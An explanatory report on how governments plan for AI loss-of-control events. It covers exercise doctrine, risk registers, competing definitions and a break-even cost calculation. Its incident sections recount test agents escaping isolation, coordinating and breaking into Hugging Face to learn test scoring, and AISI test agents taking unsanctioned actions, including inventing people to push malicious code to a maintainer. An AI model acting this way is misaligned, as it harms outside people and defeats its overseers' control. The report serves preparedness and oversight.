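# Government Scenario Planning for Loss of Control over AI

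## How governments prepare for rare and severe events

In government, scenario planning means describing a possible emergency, rehearsing the response, and writing down who will do what if it happens. Governments do this for pandemics, floods, cyberattacks, terrorism and nuclear war. Loss of control over AI is a newer subject for these methods. It means an event in which an AI system acts outside human authority and the people responsible cannot stop or correct it in time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and developers are the companies that train such models.

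### Origins

Armies have played wargames since the nineteenth century, but civilian planning with scenarios began during the Cold War. In the mid-1950s the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, ran political games in which its analysts and a few diplomats played national governments. Herman Kahn, a physicist there, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war could begin and continue, and called them scenarios, a word from the film business. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so there was no record from which to compute the odds, and anyone who wanted to think about such a war in detail had to invent cases. In the early 1960s the Pentagon adopted the method and ran political-military games for serving officials about crises such as the one over Berlin.

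Officials still use "scenario" in Kahn's sense, to mean a described course of events against which they test their decisions, without claiming that the events will happen. The Cabinet Office, in its *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), likewise tells British planners that exercises do not predict the future. Exercises let participants see the consequences of their actions while there is still time to make changes.

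### The bodies that do the work

In the United States, the National Security Council brings together the heads of the main departments under the president, and its White House staff coordinate policy among those departments. The council has no responders of its own. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates federal help to the states after disasters. It also maintains the national exercise doctrine, DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The first volume of the doctrine dates from 2002, according to the preface of DHS's *HSEEP* (2007). FEMA's National Exercise Division reviews the doctrine every six years or as needed, so the 2020 edition is due for review in 2026.

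The British counterpart is the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. COBR, short for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, refers both to the crisis meetings of ministers and officials held there and to the staff and arrangements behind them. *The Amber Book* (2025), the Cabinet Office's manual for crises in central government, describes three tiers of response. Police, fire services, hospitals and local authorities deal with most emergencies alone. If the effects spread too far for them, a lead government department coordinates the response, normally the one that already makes policy on the subject. COBR becomes involved when the consequences are national, when they spread from one sector into others, or when the lead department lacks the means to coordinate the response. The listed grounds also include a rare or unique event that differs substantially from existing planning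 assumptions.

### Assessing, planning and equipping

DHS describes preparedness as a cycle in which officials assess threats, write plans, organise and equip, train, hold exercises, evaluate them and make improvements. The Cabinet Office describes a similar cycle of eight stages that also includes responding to a real emergency and recovering from it.

Governments record the risks they assess in a risk register, a list of possible emergencies usually ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public one, the National Risk Register. The UK Government (2025) describes the classified version as its single authoritative account of the most serious acute risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a lead department estimates how likely each risk is within the next two to five years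 and how bad it would be, and a panel of experts with an independent chair reviews the estimate. Each entry also has a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of the risk that planners consider plausible enough to plan for. The same plan lists AI among the longer-term challenges, as a source of risk to the economy, jobs and social trust.

The choice of worst case matters because every later step depends on it. Before Covid-19, the British government based its worst case for a pandemic on influenza. The Cabinet Office reports that it has since widened its approach to cover all five routes of transmission. It is now reviewing the method of the whole assessment, including whether to consider several scenarios for a single risk. Any changes will take effect from 2027.

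Planners use the scenario to work out which response capabilities they would need, meaning things a government can do in a crisis, like evacuating a town. DHS has jurisdictions express each capability as a target with a task, a size and a time limit, such as containing and beginning to clean up hazardous releases at a given number of sites within a given number of hours of an incident. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment compares 23 response capabilities with the reasonable worst cases. In 2026 the government had a red team review this assessment for the first time. A red team looks for faults in a plan or judgement made by others, who then have to answer its objections.

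The next product is the contingency plan, which sets out in writing, before an event, who will do what, on what signal and under which powers. The signal, called a trigger, is an observable condition agreed beforehand that starts a planned action. In Britain, *The Amber Book* applies to every kind of crisis. Beneath it, the UK Government keeps internal plans for each catastrophic risk, which divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The government also has the "War Books", classified plans for direct threats against the country. Defence Online (2026) reported that officials last updated them in 2004 and are now revising them.

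A playbook is shorter than a plan and subordinate to it. It sets out the steps for one type of incident, such as what a duty officer does in the first hour after a cyberattack on a hospital network. Officials use the word loosely, though. For example, the "Governance playbook" chapter of *The Amber Book* lists committees to choose from.

Governments also prepare for crises by training staff. Since 2023, more than 4,500 civil servants, including over 155 of the most senior, have attended the Cabinet Office's crisis management programme. This figure measures only attendance, and exercises are needed to find out how those people would act under pressure.

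### Exercises

DHS divides exercises into discussion-based exercises, in which participants talk, and operations-based exercises, in which they act in real time. The main types differ in what they require and what they produce.

| Exercise | What happens | Main product, besides an after-action report |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Officials draft something together | A plan, a procedure or an agreement on mutual aid |
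| Tabletop exercise | Officials talk through their response to a scenario; no people or equipment move | Proposed changes to plans and procedures |
| Wargame (DHS: "game"; Cabinet Office: "stress test") | Players' decisions change what happens next, usually against an opponent | The decision points that matter most, and a judgement on the plan or strategy |
| Drill | One organisation practises one function | Evidence on whether staff can carry out the procedure as written |
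| Functional exercise | Staff run their command posts in real time, while crews and equipment usually stay where they are | An assessment of management and coordination |
| Full-scale exercise (Cabinet Office: "live play") | Several agencies send people and equipment to a site | Evidence on the plan and on the resources it needs |

Many British agencies use tabletop exercises more than any other kind, largely because they are cheap and quick to arrange. A facilitator presents the scenario in phases, adds new facts called injects, such as a weather forecast or the minutes of a meeting, and asks the group what it would do. The Cabinet Office suggests groups of five to eight. The template report in the annexes to its *Exercising Best Practice* states that the exercise did not test individual competence. Such assurances help people speak freely, but they also mean that a smooth tabletop is weak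 evidence that the same people would perform well in a real emergency.

In a wargame the participants have to live with their decisions. The Cabinet Office, which prefers "stress test" as the less military name, divides the players into cells. The red cell plays the hazard or the adversary. The blue cell holds the main responsibility for the response, and a green cell supports it. Each turn has four steps:

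1. The red cell sets out what has gone wrong.
2. The blue cell, with help from the green, explains how it would respond.
3. The red cell challenges that response.
4. The exercise director settles which decisions carry over into the next turn.

The suggested timetable for each turn is one fifth for the opening, three fifths for response and challenge together, and one fifth for the settlement. A panel of experienced outsiders can rule on disputed points.

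A red cell is a group of players inside the game, whereas a red team examines a plan from outside and does not have to play a role. The Cabinet Office warns against confusing the two, but another passage of the same guidance treats playing the opposition as a branch of red teaming. Among AI developers, a red team is usually a group that attacks a model to find out how it can misbehave.

Full-scale exercises are among the most expensive types. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, people and equipment may go to the scene and respond as if a real incident had occurred. In a press notice titled *UK tests emergency response to the malicious use of hazardous substances*, Counter Terrorism Policing announced a recent British exercise that brought together up to 600 people from the emergency services, the armed forces and partner agencies. The organisers called it highly successful in the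 notice, which is much weaker evidence than an after-action report would be.

DHS advises building up from simple exercises to complex ones over several years, around the same priorities. Britain's National Exercise Programme has a timetable of annual top-tier exercises, according to *Emergencies*, a ministerial answer by Jarvis (2025). Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise the country has held, took three main days and involved central departments, the devolved governments and local responders. Roch Valley Radio reported that a wargame called Albiston Shadow is to follow, on "hybrid" attacks below the threshold of conventional war, and that ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to take part.

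The Cabinet Office wants planners to set an exercise's objectives first and then write a scenario that serves them. A scenario for practising crisis procedures only has to be plausible enough that participants do not dispute it, but one for examining a particular risk needs credible detail about that risk's causes and effects. This is fairly easy for an air crash but much harder when experts disagree about how the event would unfold.

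### Evaluation and correction

Evaluators compare what the participants did with what the plans called for, then look for the cause of any difference, a step DHS calls root cause analysis. British practice is to hold a "hot" debrief before people leave the room and a "cold" one within a few weeks, after the evaluators have had time to think. The resulting after-action report, which the Cabinet Office calls a post-exercise report, records what the exercise or real response showed and what should change.

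DHS attaches an improvement plan to the report because the report does not fix problems by itself. Participants meet to agree on corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline, and officials track the actions until completion. These actions can be small. In DHS's own example, several organisations in an imaginary Central City get confused about their roles when hazardous materials escape, and the remedy is a seminar to clarify who does what. Because the seminar could take place on schedule without resolving the confusion, DHS also asks for some way of validating corrections after officials have made them, which often means another exercise.

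### A regional power failure from scenario to changed plan

In a hypothetical example, a region of 800,000 people has, as its reasonable worst case, an ice storm that cuts off all electricity for three days in January. Under the contingency plan, the energy department leads the response. Hospitals switch to diesel generators with fuel for 24 hours, and a commercial supplier refills the tanks.

The department holds a tabletop exercise with the hospitals, the water company, the mobile networks, the grid operator, the police and the fuel supplier. At hour zero the facilitator announces the power failure, and everyone follows the plan without difficulty. At hour six the batteries at the mobile masts run out, and nobody can phone the hospitals' on-call engineers. At hour eighteen three hospitals and the water company all ask for diesel. The supplier's manager says that the pumps at his depot run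 on mains electricity and that he has promised the same two tankers to all four customers.

The root cause of this finding is that each organisation signed its own fuel contract and nobody added the contracts up. The after-action report lists two corrective actions due by the end of June. The supplier must install a generator at the depot, and a named official in the energy department must draw up a priority list for fuel. The contingency plan now includes that list and a trigger. If the grid operator forecasts an outage of more than twelve hours, the tankers leave for the first hospital without a further meeting. In the autumn, a drill checks that the depot generator starts. The control rooms then hold a functional exercise in which they work through the first day in real time with their mobile phones switched off.

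Governments also learn from real failures at the evaluation stage of the cycle. The National Energy System Operator investigated and reported on the March 2025 outage at the North Hyde substation, which closed Heathrow Airport. The government responded in November 2025 with a list of actions, and the Cabinet Office expects some of them to help other sectors prepare for power cuts too.

The ice storm is easier to plan for than a saboteur because it does not react to the repair crews. Suppose the department replays the case as a wargame, with a red cell playing a saboteur in place of the weather. The red cell can wait until the blue cell has committed both tankers and then block the road to the depot. If the priority list has leaked, the red cell can also work out which delivery to stop. The improved plan would still help, but the department would have to ask how much of it an opponent could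 learn, and what the hospitals would do if the first tanker never arrived.

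## What loss of control means to a planner, and whether to plan for it

Everyone in the region would notice the start of the ice storm in the power-failure example, but an AI system may start acting outside human authority without any obvious sign. Published definitions of loss of control also differ on which events count. Officials have to settle on a definition before they write a contingency plan, because it determines when the plan applies.

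### Published definitions

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because of the word "potentially", officials have to judge what an incident might have become, and two of them could reasonably disagree about the same minor incident.

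The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, sets a higher bar. Its 2025 edition defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". This definition suits research on the worst outcomes, but it makes a poor trigger for an emergency plan because responders find out that they have no clear path only after trying the methods they know.

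Two legal texts define loss of control much more broadly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 lists several kinds of behaviour, such as acting contrary to instructions or beyond the intended scope, and any one of them counts as loss of control. Read literally, the bill covers a coding assistant that edits a file after its user told it to leave the file alone.

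Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared these wordings and concluded that a single definition would not be enough. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for their costs to be estimated. They proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

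| Degree | What happens | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, which people contain easily | Losses below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent deletes a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
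| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the bounded category and four into the strict one. None was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control.

The $1.4 billion line comes from a 2011 assessment in which DHS and the US intelligence agencies set the losses at which a hazard becomes a national-level event. Stix and colleagues took the assessment's $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data and adjusted it for inflation. The threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore be a national-level event under the assessment, but only a deviation in the taxonomy. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are not exact, and a government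 that adopted the degrees would need to choose its own.

The published scenarios contain little information about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used each scenario's estimated cost to measure both severity and persistence. As a result, their graph cannot distinguish an event that does enormous damage in ten minutes and then stops from one that does modest damage and continues for months despite every attempt to end it. Planners would prepare for those two events in very different ways.

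The degrees are still useful for deciding how much to prepare. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same study, warns that treating all degrees alike could lead governments to overreact to minor failures and under-prepare for serious crises. But a duty officer cannot classify an event by its total cost until it is over.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military systems, offers a test the officer could use. Control has failed when accountable people can no longer, in the time available, prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authority. The test requires no proof of what the system was trying to do. The important element is time, which has to cover noticing the problem, deciding what to do, acting, and checking that the action worked. A shutdown command that takes one second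 is of little use if nobody notices the problem for a week.

This is close to the working definition of loss of control, which also depends on whether people can stop or correct the system in time.

### Misuse, malfunction and attacks by people

In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses an AI system to cause it, like a fraudster who has a model write thousands of convincing letters, so the police have someone to look for. Misuse overlaps with loss of control if the person deliberately builds a system that is hard to stop. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 follows the International AI Safety Report in counting this as a form of "active" loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control. Such an event would begin as misuse and become loss of control once even the person who released the system could not recall it. Officials would then need both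 a criminal investigation and a technical response.

The briefing also describes "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI systems properly. They may trust automated decisions too much, be unable to check them fast enough, or have little choice because competitors are automating everything. This can happen over years, with no single day when control ends. Emergency plans don't suit such a slow change, although they would matter if it ended in a sudden failure.

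In an ordinary malfunction, an AI system gives wrong results or stops working, but the people in charge can still override it or switch it off. If a hospital's scheduling system books two operations into one theatre, for example, a clerk can correct the list. In a loss of control, people can no longer intervene, whatever the cause. Stix and colleagues list both plain malfunction and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, as possible causes.

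Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described four incidents in cybersecurity tests where a partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the open internet. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. The original fault was a human configuration error, which can be removed by fixing the configuration, but anyone affected would still see an intrusion.

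Loss of control is easy to confuse with a cyberattack directed by people, because the victim sees stolen passwords, unfamiliar accounts and data leaving the network in either case. A government can threaten, arrest or sanction human attackers to make them stop. It cannot do this to AI agents, but the company running them can end the attack by shutting down the computers they run on, if it knows the agents are its own. A government therefore needs attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack or failure, to choose a response that will work.

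### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including an unreleased research model, could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran them as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by using passwords and access keys left exposed online and exploiting software flaws.

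| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents misusing an internal software store; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the store, and they take it offline |
| 7 July | The cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
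| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual behaviour in a test, with no visible link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
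| 21 July | OpenAI makes the link public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Attribution came nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI. OpenAI later paused other training as well.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers. The scale of the coordination was more striking than the damage. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organisation that tests AI models, worked on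 the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

No person ordered the attack. The agents were trying to pass their tests, some of which could not be solved as set. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while The Decoder reported that the goal was to steal test solutions.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them long, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR reports that the text notes any omission important to its conclusions. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, and the table's dates for those steps come mostly from OpenAI's account.

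OpenAI did not end the attack either. Activity fell from 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same time. METR does not know why. On 19 July other agents were still gaining access inside OpenAI's own systems. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test, removed accounts that the agents had created and cut the test environment's outside connections. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but they later found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July.

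### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British science department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

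In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

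The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI did not detect the actions sooner because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The secure environment was designed with an internet connection, so the agents did not break out of it.

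The table does not rank the models by safety. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. But some agents did the same things with correct instructions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, and it cannot say how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

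It also matters whether the model understood that its targets were real. If it believed that everything was simulated, the case would look more like a badly labelled test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Anthropic, the model's developer, accepts in a separate assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), that the actions went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Planners should not let a model's statement that it is only in a test delay the response.

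### Where the definitions place the two cases

| Definition | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Probably loss of control, if the consequences were "potentially catastrophic" | Arguable for the same reason |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | No: OpenAI had a clear way to regain control | No: AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |
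| EU Code of Practice | Yes if read literally; no if the effect on the EU market must be significant | The same |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation |
| Outside human authority and not stopped in time | Yes, for a short period and with limited damage | A near miss |

The two entries for Stix and colleagues come from applying their $1.4 billion threshold, since they published before either event. They argue that the EU code should not cover deviations, because the code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant impact on the European market.

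The last row depends on what "in time" means. At Hugging Face, the agents completed an intrusion before the company responsible for them knew about it, which is a loss of control even though they were easy to shut down later. AISI also learned late, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action, but the most serious attempt had failed on its own. The Eurasia Review article likewise describes it as unauthorised activity followed by containment.

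A plan based only on the International AI Safety Report's wording would not have applied to either event, while one based on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply every time an assistant disobeyed its user, and officials would soon ignore it. A better trigger for a response is an AI system acting outside its authority when the people responsible have not yet shown that they can stop it. Planners can then use the degrees to decide how large the response should be.

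### The argument for planning

The case for a contingency plan rests on five premises, each of which critics can dispute: the event is possible, the harm could be very large, improvised responses do worse than planned ones, a plan can help even if planners don't know the details in advance, and the plan's cost is proportionate.

The first criticism is that the risk is speculative. In January 2026, the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. The two July incidents have weakened the claim that AI systems cannot yet undermine human control, but both incidents occurred in tests with safeguards off. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor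 of more than 100.

The premise requires only that the event can happen, though, and a small one has already happened at Hugging Face. The conditions will recur, because developers and government testers also have to run models without safeguards to measure what they can do. Unsanctioned actions also happen outside tests. Eurasia Review cites a 9 October report by Anthropic of unintended actions by Claude, several of which occurred in regular use and all of which had minimal real-world effects. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, had already said in October 2025 that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though he was not forecasting film plots.

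The evidence for a large event is weaker. Somani and colleagues call the risk increasingly plausible but acknowledge that researchers disagree about which abilities would lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues go further and argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid the threat forever, because that would require every highly capable system to run for its whole service life without a serious malfunction. Their argument does not include a date. An event with a yearly probability of 0.2% is also almost certain to happen eventually, but it would take about 350 years to become more likely than not.

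Estimates of the harm come from scenarios too. Stix and colleagues could include only scenarios with a cost attached, and they calculated half of those costs using their own rough assumptions. They note that extinction scenarios may be over-represented because extinction is easy to define and its cost is easy to estimate. A sceptic can fairly say that scenarios selected this way are no evidence of how large a real event would be.

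Planners can instead start by asking what the AI system is connected to. The House of Lords Library similarly says that the impact would depend on the system's powers and objectives. Governments already have estimates of the damage from a long power failure or the loss of hospital computers, and those estimates hold whatever the cause. Anyone who accepts that AI agents will operate such systems has reason to expect large losses without taking a view on extinction. A response plan would be useless after extinction, but it can help governments handle bounded events and stop some of them from getting worse.

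People with good technical skills may not need a government plan to respond well. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI assembled a company-wide response once it understood the problem. But AISI owned the machines, knew which tests were running and had the authority to stop them, advantages that a government would lack in a national emergency. OpenAI had the same advantages, yet its on-call staff let the test continue in June. After the July takeover of the software store, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how much the messages between agents mattered, and testing resumed within two days. OpenAI has since said that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is centralising its incident response. The comparison is weak because the two organisations faced different problems, but it suggests that skilled staff can miss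 the importance of an event when nobody has decided beforehand what should make them stop.

The most serious objection to a plan is that it could falsely reassure ministers. They might see a plan for AI loss of control and assume that someone knows how to stop the system, when perhaps nobody does. Somani and colleagues warn that containment, which means stopping an AI system from acting further or spreading to other computers, may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Ordinary security tools may also not be enough.

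Much of the response does not depend on these unknowns. In both incidents, staff ended runs, isolated machines, kept records and contacted the people affected, and they would have done most of this after an attack by human hackers too. These are no-regret measures, which help whichever cause proves true, at an acceptable cost. Other examples are a current list of emergency contacts at developers and data centres, and a tested way to run a hospital without its AI tools. The plan could still give false reassurance, so it should record where containment might fail and what officials would do next. Officials should also try to make the plan fail in exercises before they rely on it.

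The critics' final premise is that the money would do more good in prevention, such as safety research or stricter testing before release. Prevention has a clear advantage because it can avoid the harm altogether, but testing misses things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, emerged only in monitored internal use after an initial review. It concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that more of the effort should go into staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. Somani and colleagues also recommend both prevention and planning. Monitoring serves both purposes, so spending on it does not require choosing between them.

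Planning could also alarm the public. A published plan could make exaggerated claims more credible, or make an ordinary software fault look like the start of a catastrophe. Governments already plan for pandemics and nuclear war without causing panic, and they can keep the sensitive parts classified. Having no plan also risks alarm. Stix and colleagues fear that without a workable definition people will "cry wolf" over minor failures and the public will stop believing the warnings. An agreed scale would let a minister say that an incident was a deviation and explain why.

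### An illustrative break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how likely the event would have to be for a plan to pay for itself. All of the starting figures are illustrative. Suppose that a plan costs $200 million a year, including staff, equipment and exercises, and that it would reduce the loss from a $1 trillion event by 10%, which is $100 billion. The plan pays for itself if

yearly probability × $100 billion > $200 million,

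that is, if the probability is above 0.2%, or one in 500 each year. In general, the break-even probability is C / (r × L), where C is the yearly cost of the plan, L is the loss without a plan and r is the share of the loss that the plan prevents.

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| The plan costs $50 million a year | 0.05% |
| The plan costs $1 billion a year | 1% |
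| The plan prevents 50% of the loss | 0.04% |
| The plan prevents 1% of the loss | 2% |
| The loss is $100 billion | 2% |
| The loss is $100 billion and the plan prevents 1% of it | 20% |
| The loss is $30 billion, like the cheapest scenario that Stix and colleagues costed | 6.7% |
| The loss is $1.4 billion, their lower limit for loss of control | More than one event a year |

The answer depends heavily on the events being large. For an event at the $1.4 billion line, the plan would save only $140 million, less than it costs each year. The effects of pessimistic assumptions also multiply, so a plan that looks like good value under one of them can look like very poor value under two.

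The calculation can also include the objections. If the plan leads officials to shut down important services needlessly once every five years, at a cost of $1 billion each time, its effective cost doubles to $400 million a year and the break-even probability doubles to 0.4%. False reassurance can also raise the break-even point. If developers take slightly less care because the government has a plan, and the yearly probability rises by one in 10,000, expected losses rise by $90 million a year even with the plan in place, and the break-even point rises from 0.2% to 0.29%. But if the same staff and equipment save $50 million a year in ordinary cyberattacks, the break-even point falls to 0.15%.

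Prevention and response also affect each other's value. Cutting the probability by 10% saves as much on average as cutting the loss by 10%, so the better investment is whichever costs less. If officials put the yearly probability at 0.3%, the plan pays for itself. If better safety research then halves the probability to 0.15%, the plan no longer pays for itself unless it has other benefits.

The 10 runs out of 122 at AISI do not give the missing probability. They show how often some models took unsanctioned actions in one unusual test, and most of those actions could not have caused a loss close to $1 trillion. For this calculation, experts only have to judge whether the yearly probability is above or below the break-even point of 0.2%, but those who expect a large event within decades and those who doubt that it will ever happen could disagree even on that. The government can set the plan's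 cost in a budget, and exercises can give it some idea of whether a 10% reduction is realistic, but it has to rely on scenarios for the probability and the size of the loss.

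## Choosing scenarios when the probabilities are unknown

The break-even calculation depends on a yearly probability that nobody can measure. Planners call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Governments still have to decide which events to prepare for, and Britain does so by ranking them.

### Ranking by likelihood and impact

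For the National Security Risk Assessment, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, then scores it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes the scenario as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely outcome. If a department writes a more extreme scenario, the impact score goes up and the likelihood score goes down, so the risk moves across the grid even though nobody has learned anything new about it. In a Cabinet Office letter to a scientific adviser, *2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA)*, Hammond (2019) agreed that this problem should be one of two priorities for improvement, along with how to assess risks that depend on one another.

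The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published part of the Cabinet Office's earlier instructions to departments, including the rules for adding a risk to the list. The event had to be a civil emergency or a serious threat to national security, and harmful enough to challenge central government. It also had to be credibly possible within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, a department could instead show that somebody had the intent and ability to carry one out, and that Britain was vulnerable. Officials tried to leave out any risk whose consequences resembled those of a more likely one.

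Some of these rules have changed. The UK Government published the newest public edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July with a short companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

| | Earlier instructions | Guide to the 2026 register |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Two years | Five years for non-malicious risks, two for malicious ones |
| Likelihood floor | In general, 1 in 100,000 in the next year | None stated; the lowest band covers everything below 0.2% |
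| Worst case | Challenging but plausible, with evidence behind it | The worst plausible version, leaving out highly unlikely extremes |
| Slow-moving or "chronic" risks | On the same list, as an increase over a set period | In a separate analysis with its own method |

The likelihood bands now run from below 0.2% to above 25%, with intermediate boundaries at 1% and 5%. The break-even probability in the earlier example, 0.2% a year, comes to about 1% over five years, which is the boundary between the second and third bands. Someone who put the yearly probability at 2% would place the same event in the fourth band, and a sceptic would place it in the first.

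*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two-year horizon and the likelihood floor exclude the novel, uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. The objection to the horizon is partly out of date, since the horizon for non-malicious risks is now five years. The floor is also lower than it sounds, because a yearly probability of 0.2% is 200 times the floor. The need for evidence is a bigger obstacle. Under the earlier instructions, officials could set a risk aside if there was too little evidence to assess it, and a large loss of control fits that description. The separate process for attacks would not help much, because it requires officials to assess a perpetrator's intent, and a loss of control may have no human perpetrator.

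Classifying AI as a chronic risk creates another difficulty. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) includes the impact of AI among 26 medium- and long-term risks. Chronic risks wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years, whereas acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response. Gradual, "passive" loss of control is a chronic risk, but an intrusion like the three-day one at Hugging Face is an acute risk. If officials treat the whole subject as chronic, they will have no worst case to plan against for sudden events.

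The 2026 guide partly deals with this by requiring departments to show how AI and other chronic risks make acute ones worse. Its example is AI that helps people launch cyberattacks faster, which is misuse. The guide names no loss-of-control event among the new or most significant risks. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, did not say that it would, but said that the science department's own AI risk register includes loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

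### What the reviewers criticised

The Lords committee, which heard 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the assessment, concluded that the grid of likelihood and impact could mislead ministers and give them false confidence. Some likelihood estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Each step on the likelihood scale was a tenfold difference at the time, so a risk with such an uncertain estimate could easily be in the wrong row. The steps in the 2026 register are only about fivefold, which makes the scale look more precise without improving the estimates.

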